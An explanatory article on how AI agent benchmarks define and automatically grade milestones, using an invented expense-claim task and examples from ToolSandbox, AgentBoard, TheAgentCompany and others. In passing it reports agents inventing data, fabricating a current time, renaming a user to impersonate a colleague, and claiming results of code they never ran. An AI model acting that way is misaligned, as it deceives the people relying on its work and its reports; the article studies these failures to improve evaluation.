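# Automated grading of milestones in AI agent benchmarks, and the tasks it can cover

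## What milestones are and why agent benchmarks grade them

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal, then carries out each command the model issues, such as opening a file, clicking a button or querying a database, and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops or reaches its step limit. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents, with a method of scoring each attempt. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents, track progress between model releases, and estimate what an agent could do in real work.

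The simplest score records only whether the agent finished the task. Many benchmarks now also record milestones, which are defined intermediate results that an agent either reaches or doesn't. Papers also call them checkpoints, subgoals, landmarks or steps. Each benchmark needs a way to check, often thousands of times, whether an agent reached a milestone. The method affects which tasks the benchmark can include and how its scores can be wrong.

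### Tasks, trajectories and final states

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from January 2026, provides useful terms. A task is one test with fixed inputs and success criteria. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators normally repeat the same task several times, and each run is called an attempt. Evaluators test the model along with the program around it, so a score describes both together.

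Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full sequence of what the agent did and what it observed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) writes it as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows it. Afterwards, evaluators usually have an execution log, a saved record of the trajectory that can be incomplete. For instance, a log of commands without their output shows that the agent opened a document but not what was in it.

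The final state is the files, database records and other contents of the environment when the attempt ends. It can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

A grader is whatever uses this evidence to decide whether the agent reached a result. Outcome grading uses only the final state, while step grading follows the trajectory. A grader can check some milestones, such as "a reservation exists", from the final state, but others leave no evidence there. For example, *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot runs experiments on laboratory apparatus, requires the agent to restore the bench afterwards, so the grader needs the record of the run to tell whether the agent ever took a valid reading.

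The narrowest form of step grading, which requires particular actions in a particular order, tends to work badly. Anthropic advises against it because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Milestone designers therefore try to specify a result and leave the route open. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of hacking exercises whose milestones are observable results, such as recovering credentials or obtaining a first shell on the target machine, whichever tool the agent used. *DynaRev* (2026) tests web agents whose instructions change partway through, and two agents can likewise reach the same milestone through different pages and different numbers of steps. It detects milestones only from the current browser page, so progress that doesn't show on that page can't serve as a milestone, however important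 it is.

### An expense claim with five milestones

In one invented task, an agent has to file an expense claim for an employee back from a business trip. It can open the company's policy document, the employee's mailbox, a messaging system and the expense system. One of the three receipts, from the hotel, is dated a week after the trip ended. Its amount matches the card statement, so the correct total ($1,090.50) is clear. But the policy requires asking the manager about any receipt that conflicts with the dates of the trip.

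| Milestone | Evidence it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Find the account code in the policy document | A log entry for the open page; later, perhaps, the code in the claim form |
| Save the three receipts | Three files in a folder |
| Enter the correct total | A number in a database record |
| Ask the manager clearly about the conflicting receipt | A message in the messaging system |
| Submit the claim | A status field that changes from "draft" to "submitted" |

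The total is easy to grade because a program can read one field, compare it with 1,090.50, and return the same result every time. A program can check submission the same way, and the receipts too if the instructions tell the agent where to save them.

Finding the account code is harder to grade, because it is an event in the trajectory and need not change anything in the environment. If the right code is in the form, the agent probably found it in the policy, though it may have copied it from an old claim. If the form is blank, the agent may still have found the code and then got stuck.

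The message to the manager poses a different problem, because all the evidence is available but interpreting it is difficult. Suppose one agent writes "Please look at the hotel receipt" and another writes "The hotel receipt has the date 14 May, but the trip ended on 7 May. Should I include it?" A program can confirm that both messages reach the right person and mention the right receipt, but it takes judgement to recognise that only the second gives the manager a question to answer.

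Real tasks of this kind are messier. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes an expense claim. One agent took 493 steps across five applications on this task and earned 76% of the credit.

### What a run of failures hides

Binary completion scores an attempt 1 if the agent did the whole task correctly and 0 otherwise. If two agents each try the expense claim ten times and never complete it, both score 0 out of 10. But Agent A reaches only one of the five milestones per attempt on average, finding the account code and then getting no further, while Agent B reaches four, typically everything except a clear question to the manager. The partial score is the weighted share of a task's milestones that the agent reached, according to the grader. With equal weights, it is 1/5 = 0.2 for Agent A and 4/5 = 0.8 for Agent B.

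Ten failures are also weaker evidence about a single agent than they look. If the agent's true chance of finishing is p, and the attempts are independent, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. That probability is 90% when p is 1%, 35% when p is 10%, and 5% when p is about 26%. So an agent that scores 0 out of 10 could be unable to finish any claims, or it could be one that would finish one in five on average.

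More attempts would narrow the range, but they cost money. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran three attempts per model on each exercise, and the chance of three straight failures falls to the same 5% level only when the true chance of success is about 63%. Their exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent breaks into a machine to recover a hidden string called a flag. In preliminary testing, no agent obtained the final flag in any of the ten core challenges, but in the main runs, the ten models' average milestone completion ranged from 5% to 35%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a price cap excluded the most expensive models and a language model judged the milestones. The gap between top and bottom is probably real, since the reported intervals (29–44% for the best model, 3–10% for the worst) are far apart.

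Stronger models have produced the same pattern on a harder test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to the news site The Decoder. If AISI had graded only completion, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as every weaker model before it. Completion becomes informative again once agents begin to succeed. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, although with so few attempts luck could explain a good part of that gain.

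By the same reasoning, Khanal and colleagues use the partial score as their main measure wherever the rate of repeated full success is near zero. Scoring only full success would give zero both to an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks on a two-hour job and to an agent that completes one.

Milestones also help to locate a failure. *EmbodiedLab* uses six nested milestones, from the robot's first action on the apparatus, through the first valid reading, to the restored bench. The last milestone an agent reaches shows where the attempt broke down. Some failures are not the agent's fault. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. AISI notes that software bugs can also interfere with an attempt and make the pass rate an underestimate of what the agent can do. If every agent reaches the same milestone and none gets past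 it, that point is a good place to start looking for a bug.

A fair objection to partial scores is that the employee does not get four-fifths of the money for a claim that is four-fifths done. Agent B may also be doing harm, since it submits claims that it should have held until the manager replied. Partial scores can also hide differences in completion rates. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score (49.5% and 48.9%), but GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%. Completion rates matter more to anyone deciding whether to give an agent real work. It is sensible to publish both kinds of score, as *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) does for web agents that gather and organise information. It reports a success rate that requires every step to be correct, along with three measures of partial success.

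### Programs, models and people as graders

A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. A programmatic check is code that gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same evidence. A model grader is a language model that reads evidence from the attempt and returns a verdict, usually using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. People can use a rubric too. Any of these graders can give a false pass, which credits the agent with a milestone it did not reach, or a false fail, which denies it a milestone it did reach. A program that searched the message to the manager for the word "hotel" would give the vague version a false pass. A program that compared totals as text might give "1090.50" a false fail because the designer had typed the total with a comma.

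Cheaper and more repeatable checks restrict the task more. Code costs almost nothing to run, but it can only check a result that it can access, in a form the designer foresaw, with one right value or a manageable set of them. Code can therefore check the total on the expense claim but not the clarity of the message. A designer who uses only code has to drop the clarity milestone or replace it with something checkable, such as whether the agent clicked a button marked "query this receipt", and then the task no longer tests whether the agent can write a clear question. A model grader can read the message, but its verdict may vary from one reading to the next, and somebody has to compare its verdicts with human ones before relying on it. Human experts can judge the widest range of work but are far too slow to judge all of it. The raters employed by Al-Kaswan and colleagues often needed several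 hours per attempt at first, and a little under an hour once they knew the exercises. A benchmark's task range, the variety of task types it can include, depends heavily on which of these limitations its designers accept.

### From one hidden string to dozens of milestones

*Cybench* (2024) takes its tasks from capture-the-flag contests and gives an agent a score of 1 for producing the flag. This check needs no judge, and because the flag is a string that an agent can hardly guess, producing it is good evidence that the agent did the work. But many of the tasks were too hard for the models of the time, so *Cybench* added subtasks with goals of their own. Earlier that year, *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a score based on subgoals for much the same reason, since success rates close to zero made it hard to tell models apart.

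The number of milestones per task then grew. TheAgentCompany often had fewer than three. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which followed its pattern, set three to five and hid them from the agent. By June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* averaged 27.25. Much of the increase comes from longer tasks. The median task took a person about two minutes in the first OSWorld, where a plain pass or fail worked well enough, and takes about 1.6 hours in the new version.

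*Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) still scores security agents by searching the submitted answer for a hidden string, or flag, ignoring capitalization. Other recent work tries to add milestones without writing each list by hand. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that builds a checklist for each task automatically, ties the items to quotations from the task text and to the benchmark's own executable checks, and lets the grader abstain when the log doesn't contain enough evidence. In *DynaRev* (October 2026), reaching a milestone also triggers the user's next instruction, so a false pass would send that instruction too early and change the task the agent is attempting.

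## Dividing a task into milestones

Most designers derive milestones from a solution. Someone does the task, writes down the steps, and picks out the points a grader could check. In *AndroidLens*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built milestones this way for 571 phone tasks of about 26 steps each. Their annotators split every task into parts a grader could verify, carried out each part on a phone, and saved the page where it ended. They also marked elements of that page that mattered to the task and were unlikely to change later.

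A solution shows only one of the ways to do the task. Cao and colleagues recorded some alternative paths, but only those up to three steps long, because annotation is expensive.

Hacking exercises and text games often have published walkthroughs, which save the designer the work of solving the task. Walkthroughs tend to omit failed attempts and background knowledge their writers took for granted. They may also be in the model's training data, in which case an agent can reach the milestones from memory. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private benchmark of simulated cyberattacks, avoids published exercises for this reason.

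A designer can also write milestones from the task instruction, before anyone has solved the task. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model, which reads the instruction, the list of available tools and some information about the starting state, then writes about six candidate plans. Code discards any plan that names a missing tool or contains a circular dependency. A step becomes a milestone only if it appears in more than half of the remaining plans. The generated lists included 81.9% of the tool operations in milestones that experts had written for the same tasks, and 84.0% of the operations on the generated lists matched the experts' choices. The method did worse on actions that the agent must avoid, finding 75.3% of them.

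That is a good result for a method that needs no human author, but the errors probably aren't random. An instruction usually omits whatever the agent is supposed to discover. For example, "File the expense claim" doesn't mention the manager, because that rule is in the policy document. Since one model writes all six plans, a step it tends to overlook will also be missing from most of them, and the vote will remove it.

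A tree of possible routes takes more work to build but covers more of the ways an agent could complete the task. Irregular builds such trees from past security incidents by extracting the decisions and constraints that the attackers faced and arranging them so that each branch is a route. Each node lists what must be true before an agent can take that step. Evaluators can then test a single step, one branch, or a whole campaign in which the agent chooses its own route. The tree still omits any route that the designers did not find in the incidents or think of themselves.

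A list of milestones needs to be tested, whatever its source. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RealMobile, a benchmark of 100 tasks on real phones. A language model drafted its milestones, experts corrected them, and the team revised the grading rules until the grades closely matched expert judgement on recorded attempts.

### Sequences, sets and graphs

The designer must also decide whether the order of the milestones matters. The five milestones of the expense claim can occur in 120 different orders, and a fixed sequence accepts only one of them. An agent that enters the total before looking up the account code would then lose credit, even though that order is acceptable. An unordered set accepts every order, including those in which the agent submits the claim before asking the manager about the hotel receipt.

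The designer wants the agent to do the other four things, in any order, before it submits the claim. A graph can express this. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X must happen before Y. Drawing an arrow from each of the other four milestones to "submit the claim" leaves 24 acceptable orders. The arrows can't form a loop, so this is called a directed acyclic graph.

Each arrow needs a reason. If the designer adds one from "save the receipts" to "enter the total" only because she would do the task in that order, the number of acceptable orders drops to 12, and the grader wrongly fails an agent that reads the amounts straight from the emails.

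Unordered sets of milestones are still common. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a set of plain-language notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and measures progress as the share the agent achieved. Cao and colleagues fix the order of only some milestones. Their agent must check a schedule before notifying anyone about it, but can filter products by price and brand in either order.

How the grader treats a missed milestone matters as much as the order. In *AndroidLens*, the grader moves to the next ordered milestone only after finding the current one. An agent that misses the second of five ordered milestones therefore scores 1/5, even if it reaches the last three. Shi and colleagues likewise credit a milestone only after the agent has reached everything that must precede it. This makes sense if the later steps depend on the earlier one. If they don't, or if the grader wrongly failed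 the second milestone, the agent loses credit for four milestones because of one mistake.

### AgentBoard's progress rate

AgentBoard, from 2024, is an early example of a fixed sequence. Ma and colleagues divided each goal into K subgoals, g₁ to g_K, and compared them with the state of the environment, s, after every action. The progress rate at step t is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σₖ match(sᵢ, gₖ)

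where match is 1 if the state fits a text pattern written for the subgoal, and 0 otherwise. The maximum ensures that progress never falls when an agent wanders off. For the formula to work, a subgoal has to go on counting once the agent has reached it.

One task is to put a clean egg in the microwave. Its four subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For tasks with a more direct measure of progress, such as how closely a spreadsheet resembles the finished version, Ma and colleagues used that measure instead.

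The method assumes that only one sequence of subgoals leads to the goal. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems to make this true, although agents could still take detours between subgoals. To test the progress rate against human judgement, four of the paper's authors rated 60 attempts on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings and the automatic scores had a correlation above 0.95 on every task. This agreement is impressive, but the problems were chosen or edited to suit a single sequence, so it is weaker evidence about tasks with several good routes.

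### How ToolSandbox matches milestones to a trajectory

The graph method goes back to Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, a benchmark from Apple. An agent uses up to 34 tools to manage contacts, messages, reminders and so on, while a language model plays the user. In one task the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

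- **A:** the cellular setting is on.
- **B:** the agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after A.
- **C:** the agent has called the sending tool with the right arguments, after A and B.
- **D:** the message database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text, after C.

ToolSandbox saves a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn. The grader scores how similar each milestone is to each snapshot, from 0 to 1, using a comparison suited to each field. For example, it requires an exact match for a cellular setting but scores the text of a message by overlapping word sequences. It takes the geometric mean across fields, so a wrong phone number can reduce the similarity to 0 even if the message text matches.

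Next, the grader looks for the best way to assign milestones to snapshots. With m milestones v₁ to v_m, and an assignment f that gives each one a snapshot, the score is

score₊ = max over f of (1/m) × Σᵢ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

where f can only be an assignment that respects the arrows in the graph.

In an invented example of a match, the agent finds the contact, tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again with slightly different wording. For simplicity, the second call and its effect on the database have separate snapshots. The phone number is correct and scores 1, and the new wording has a similarity of 0.64, so the geometric mean is √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8.

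| Snapshot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent searches the contacts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Agent tries to send, and the call fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Agent turns on the service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Agent calls the sending tool again | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5. Message appears in the database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best available score is (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9, from matching B, A, C and D to snapshots 1, 3, 4 and 5. If order didn't matter, the grader could take the highest number in each column and get (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95. But the perfect value for C comes from the failed call, before the service was on. Using that call would mean matching A to an earlier snapshot, where A scores 0, for a total of at most (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.7. An agent can therefore miss one milestone and still earn credit for later ones.

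ToolSandbox also has minefields, which are events that must not happen. The grader matches them to the trajectory in the same way, producing score₋, and the final score is

score = score₊ × 1[score₋ = 0]

The last term is 1 if the agent avoided every minefield and 0 otherwise. If the agent in the example had also triggered a minefield, its score would have fallen from 0.9 to 0. Any similarity above zero to a minefield counts as triggering it, so a loosely written minefield can reduce a good attempt's score to 0.

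Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields in tasks that the agent can't complete with the tools it has. In one of these, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates a time difference. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0. However, a minefield also rewards an agent for doing nothing. A small Mistral model scored 76.8 on tasks with insufficient information, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o scored 73.0 overall and the Mistral model only 29.8. Lu and colleagues regard the Mistral model's high score on these tasks as a side effect of its failure to call tools when it should.

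RealMobile has a similar rule, which the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* calls a veto. Messaging the wrong person, deleting the user's data or spending money without permission reduces the score to 0, whatever else the agent achieved.

The main drawback of dividing tasks into milestones is the human effort it takes. One expert wrote the ToolSandbox scenarios, a second played the agent to check them, and then several models attempted them in at least four rounds of tests. Lu and colleagues say that writing the intermediate milestones took detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the benchmark hard to expand.

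### Naming results and allowing for other routes

Two of the milestones in the text-message task specify a tool. This does little harm in ToolSandbox, because each domain has a general search tool that covers all the information in it. On an ordinary computer, the agent might find the phone number in an old message or an email signature. A milestone that required a contacts search would then wrongly fail the agent, while one that required only having the right number would pass it however it found the number.

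Lu and colleagues found that larger models often recalled the coordinates of famous places, while smaller models were more likely to look them up. A milestone that required a location search would penalise the larger model for knowing the answer. If the milestone were instead a reminder with the right coordinates, both models would pass.

*DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging multi-agent systems, extracts at most five milestones from a human solution and keeps them independent of particular tools. Shi and colleagues instead reject any milestone that doesn't name an available tool. This makes milestones easier to detect automatically, but it also ties the grading standard to the methods in the candidate plans.

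Sometimes a result depends on circumstances that the agent doesn't control. In one RealMobile task, the agent has to like a video on the Chinese video site Bilibili, save it as a favourite, and give it a "coin", the site's token of support. The account may not have any coins, so the agent passes the last milestone if it gives a coin, or if the account has none and the page shows that the agent didn't give one. Without the requirement that the account has no coins, an agent that never tried to give one would pass.

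Milestones like this work well when the routes separate briefly and then rejoin. ToolSandbox averages over every milestone in the graph, so each one is compulsory, and any alternatives have to fit inside a single milestone. Shi and colleagues use a cruder solution: if half of the candidate plans find a contact by name and half by phone number, neither search gets enough votes to become a milestone. The agent can still take either route, but the score doesn't show its progress at that stage.

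A tree can keep longer routes separate, but progress along different routes is then hard to compare, since two steps along a three-step route may or may not be worth more than two steps along a six-step one. No structure covers a shortcut that the designer did not anticipate. An agent that takes such a shortcut loses credit for the milestones it skipped, which can also bias later estimates of its chance of finishing.

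### How finely to divide a task

RealMobile typically divides a task into 3 to 6 milestones, to balance precision against annotation cost. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 per task, but that is roughly one for every few minutes of human work, so its milestones aren't necessarily finer-grained.

Dividing a task into more milestones makes each verdict matter less. One wrong verdict changes the score by 0.2 with five equal milestones and by about 0.04 with 27. But it also makes the score depend on where the designer divides the task. Suppose the designer of the expense claim task splits "find the account code" into four easy steps: open the document list, open the policy, scroll to the section on travel, and find the code. The task now has eight milestones instead of five.

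| What the agent reaches | Score with 5 milestones | Score with 8 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: the account code only | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Agent B: everything except a clear question to the manager | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Agent C: the receipts, the total and submission | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Agent A now ranks above Agent C, although no agent's behavior has changed. In general, if a task has m equal milestones and the designer splits one of them into k parts, the credit for that step rises from 1/m to k/(m + k − 1). Here, giving each part a quarter of the original milestone's weight would keep the credit for that step unchanged.

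The same problem can occur with short lists. In another RealMobile task, the agent must find a playlist in one app and add three of its songs to the user's favourites in QQ Music. One of the task's four equally weighted milestones is opening QQ Music, which earns as much credit as finding the right songs. None of the four, as printed in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, tests whether the songs ended up in the favourites.

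Shi and colleagues argue for grading more finely than once per attempt but less finely than once per action. Scoring every action is expensive and lets ordinary retries add noise to the scores, so they grade the stretches of the trajectory between milestones. On ToolSandbox tasks, this increased their measure of how well the scores distinguish models, from 0.027 to 0.050.

This isn't strong evidence for the division itself, because the system also stops attempts that it judges to be beyond recovery. In a test on 100 tasks, the measure was 0.0228 for whole attempts and 0.0528 for the full system, but only 0.0286 without early stopping. Removing early stopping therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the gain. Scores that spread models further apart are also not necessarily more accurate.

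### Milestones that record a required procedure

In the expense claim task, asking the manager is a milestone only because the policy requires it. This milestone checks that the agent followed a procedure, whereas "the correct total is in the form" checks progress. The advice to name a result and leave the method open applies to progress milestones. When a rule requires the agent to ask, the grader should check whether it asked.

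The same event can be either kind of milestone. If an agent copies the right account code from an old claim, it has made progress. But if the employer requires staff to check the current policy every time, the agent has also skipped a step. AgentBoard, by Ma and colleagues, has a similar requirement for its database questions, where an answer counts only if the agent looked it up.

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks for fields such as medicine, law and finance should grade procedure as well as answers, mainly because a correct answer can hide a skipped step. In the paper's trials, agents took an answer from a caption instead of examining the image, read an abstract instead of the full paper, and reported the results of code they had never run. Such shortcuts can work in a test and fail later, for example when a caption is wrong.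 A record of the procedure also helps people work out which part of a system caused a failure.

One proposal is to add a compliance checklist to each task. In one task, the agent has to identify a particular Formula One race and then find how many points drivers over 28 scored in it. The checklist for this task has twelve yes-or-no items. Nine cover whether the agent used a suitable tool, usually with several acceptable choices, and three cover whether it found the right intermediate facts. An agent that fails an early item can still pass later ones.

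GPT-4.1 answered the question correctly but added up the points itself instead of running code. That step had a high weight, so its compliance score was 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure more closely and scored 97, but it picked the wrong drivers and got the answer wrong.

A capable model doesn't seem to need to run code to add five numbers. Gritta and colleagues object that the agent skipped a mandatory step, but they don't defend making the step mandatory. The example shows how a designer's preference can become a requirement that penalises a good method. The case for grading procedure is much stronger when the rule comes from outside the benchmark, as it does in the expense claim.

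Limited evidence suggests that compliance and accuracy measure different things. On 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, o3-mini answered six correctly and had a weighted compliance score of 44.3, while GPT-4.1-mini answered five correctly and had a score of 70.2. Experts have to write the checklists and update them as tools change, and the grader needs access to the full trajectory.

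Gritta and colleagues recommend examining attempts where compliance and accuracy disagree, which is only possible if the benchmark reports them separately. Suppose one agent files a perfect expense claim without asking the manager, and another asks the manager a clear question but enters the wrong total. With five equally weighted milestones, both score 0.8. With separate scores, the first agent gets 4/4 for progress and 0/1 for procedure, while the second gets 3/4 and 1/1. An employer could trust the second agent more, since a wrong total is easier to spot on the form than a failure to ask the manager.

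## Checking milestones with a program

A programmatic check compares some record of the attempt with what the designer expected. A milestone that is easy to check in one kind of record may not appear in another, so the designer has to choose the record before writing any code.

### What each kind of evidence shows

Most checks read the final state. If the expense system holds a claim for $1,090.50, the total is right, whatever the agent reported. For this reason, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checks automatically, gives the final state priority over the trajectory. *Frontier-Bench* (Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues), a set of command-line tasks, also ignores the agent's own account when scoring an attempt.

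The final state doesn't show how the agent got there. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a record before collecting a required confirmation. The finished record can look the same whether or not the agent waited for the confirmation. A check also misses damage outside the fields it reads, so an agent that files a correct claim but also deletes a colleague's claim would still pass.

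A program can use snapshots, like the ones ToolSandbox saves at every turn, to prove that a condition held at a particular moment, and therefore the order of events. It can't detect anything that appears and disappears between two snapshots.

Some milestones, like reading the policy document, change nothing, so an event log may be the only evidence that the agent reached them. But a log entry can show that the agent issued a command without showing that the command worked or that the agent used the result.

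If a designer hides a string in only one place, like the flag in a hacking exercise, an agent that reports the string shows that it reached that place. Designers can do the same in office tasks. For example, if the right account code for a claim form appears only in one copy of the policy document, a form with that code shows that the agent found it there.

When the agent produces software, the grader can run it. In *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, the agent has to build and launch a database server, for example, and the grader checks whether the server is up. Tests like this show that the software works in the cases they cover, but they miss faults in all other cases. This is how some wrong fixes passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

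### Checks for the expense claim

The five milestones of the expense claim need several kinds of evidence. In pseudocode, the checks might look like this:

```
claim = the claim created during this attempt, if any

code_found     = text shown to the agent contains PLANTED_CODE
receipts_saved = each of the 3 receipts is in the folder
                 in at least one snapshot
total_correct  = claim exists
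                 and abs(number(claim.total) - 1090.50) < 0.005
manager_asked  = some message has recipient_id == MANAGER_ID
                 and mentions the hotel receipt
                 and was sent before claim.submitted_at, if submitted
submitted      = claim exists and claim.status == "submitted"
```

The function `number` removes dollar signs and commas, so "1,090.50" and "$1090.50" both pass. The first check reads the log and not the form, so an agent that finds the code and then gets stuck still gets credit for the milestone. This check can't detect whether the agent noticed the code on the page.

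The fourth check uses the manager's account number because names are easy to change. Xu and colleagues saw an agent fail to find the right person in the company chat and then give another user that person's name. A check that looked up the recipient by name could have passed that agent. Even with the account number, the check accepts the vague message "Please look at the hotel receipt".

### Milestones that vanish from the final state

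Suppose an agent saves the three receipts to the folder, attaches them to the claim, and then deletes the folder to tidy up. It reached the milestone of saving the receipts, but a check that reads only the final state finds no files. Such a check also misses a milestone when the agent later overwrites a correct value or restores a setting it had to change temporarily.

A designer can take snapshots, keep a log of file events, or credit the earlier milestone whenever the finished claim is correct. These remedies give different verdicts on "save the receipts" for different agents:

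| Evidence used | Saves receipts, attaches them, deletes the folder, finishes | Saves receipts, deletes them, gets stuck | Attaches receipts straight from the emails, finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Snapshot after every action | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Log of file events | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Credit from the finished claim | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Snapshots take up storage, and they miss a single command that copies, uploads and deletes the files. A log would record that command, but a typical entry contains a file's name and not its contents, so three empty files with the right names might pass.

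Crediting earlier milestones based on the finished product takes almost no extra work and allows for routes that the designer didn't foresee. But it only helps agents that finish, and partial scores are mainly for those that don't. It also doesn't suit milestones that check whether the agent followed a required procedure, since an agent can produce a perfect claim without asking the manager.

### TheAgentCompany and its wealth-management version

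TheAgentCompany applied these methods to 175 office tasks. The tasks run on copies of real workplace software for code, documents, project management and chat, and language models play the agent's colleagues. Xu and colleagues divided each task into milestones, which they call checkpoints, and gave more points to the more important ones. In the database task, the agent earns 1 point for copying the code, 3 for building the program and 2 for getting the server running. Building the program requires a non-obvious change to a settings file.

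A Python function checks most of these milestones by reading files, the state of the company's services, or the agent's trajectory. In 51 of the tasks, a language model also judges some of the work, usually after a keyword search is inconclusive. The agent gets full credit if the final product is correct, even if a check wrongly failed an intermediate step.

In one example, the agent has to close out a two-week block of work on a software project. It moves the unfinished items to the next block (2 points out of 2) and notifies the people responsible (1/1). Then it downloads the code but fails to run the script that measures test coverage (1/2), so it never produces the report (0/2) or revises it after feedback (0/1). It earns 4 of the 8 points.

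Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the tasks, and some of the complex ones took more than 10 hours each. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are fairly straightforward and leave out creative work, such as designing a system, because they had to be checked automatically. Later papers have reused the environment, including *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which gives agents a much larger set of tools.

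*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) adapted the scheme to the work of a wealth manager's assistant. All the checks run after the attempt, and the agent can reach the milestones in any order. This only works if the evidence is still there when the checks run, so Milsom turned off a default reset of the chat server that would have erased messages.

In one task, the agent must report a client's net worth. It gets 1 point for opening the files of assets and liabilities, 1 for the correct totals, and 2 for saving a one-line file in the right place with the right wording. In some tasks, a correct final file also earns the point for opening the inputs, even if the log has no record of the agent opening them. Milsom calls this "make-good" credit.

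An agent running GPT-4o passed 8 of 54 checkpoints (14.8%) on twelve of TheAgentCompany's original finance tasks and 24 of 49 (49.0%) on Milsom's twelve new ones. Milsom attributes the difference to better checks, which may be part of the reason, but the tasks were also different. The new ones gave the agent local copies of files that it had often failed to download in the original tasks.

A second experiment is easier to interpret because it kept the same tasks and changed only the instructions. When the instructions specified the files to use, the steps to follow and the output format, the agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints (69.4%). Much of the gain came from finding the right files. So a failed checkpoint can reflect gaps in the instructions as well as the agent's limits.

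### Checks that are too strict or too loose

A strict check, such as a byte-for-byte comparison, rejects a valid spreadsheet that differs from the reference only in row order or capitalization. Milsom's checks avoid this by removing currency symbols, recalculating the values from the source files and ignoring row order unless the instructions specify it.

A loose check accepts wrong work. Milsom criticises some of TheAgentCompany's checks for giving credit because a file existed or a keyword appeared in the trajectory. In the twelve original tasks, the agent often invented data when it couldn't reach the real files. A check that only looks for a file would pass a spreadsheet of invented data, but recalculating the figures would expose it.

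Loosening a check to fix false fails can create false passes. Milsom's general settings allow some numbers to be off by up to 1%. On the expense claim, a 1% tolerance would accept any total between about $1,079.60 and $1,101.40, so an agent that left out a $9 taxi fare would pass.

Language models tend to write checks that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) asked 19 models to write checks for 222 agent tasks, then ran the checks on nearly 5,000 solutions that the models had not seen. The checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless search the task allowed, and the check rejected all nine valid solutions.

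In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false fails came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Running these checks on a single correct solution would have revealed the fault. The models had no correct solution, but a human designer who derives milestones from a solution already has one.

### Testing a check before use

A designer can test a check on attempts whose correct verdict is already known. Four such attempts would each expose a different fault in careless checks for the expense claim:

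| Test attempt | Correct verdict | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | Pass | The check compares totals as text and rejects "1,090.50" |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The check finds last month's claim, which is already marked "submitted" |
| A near miss: the total omits a $9 taxi fare | Fail | The check allows an error of 1% |
| A second valid route: the agent saves the receipts as PDFs | Pass | The check looks for exact copies of the original images |

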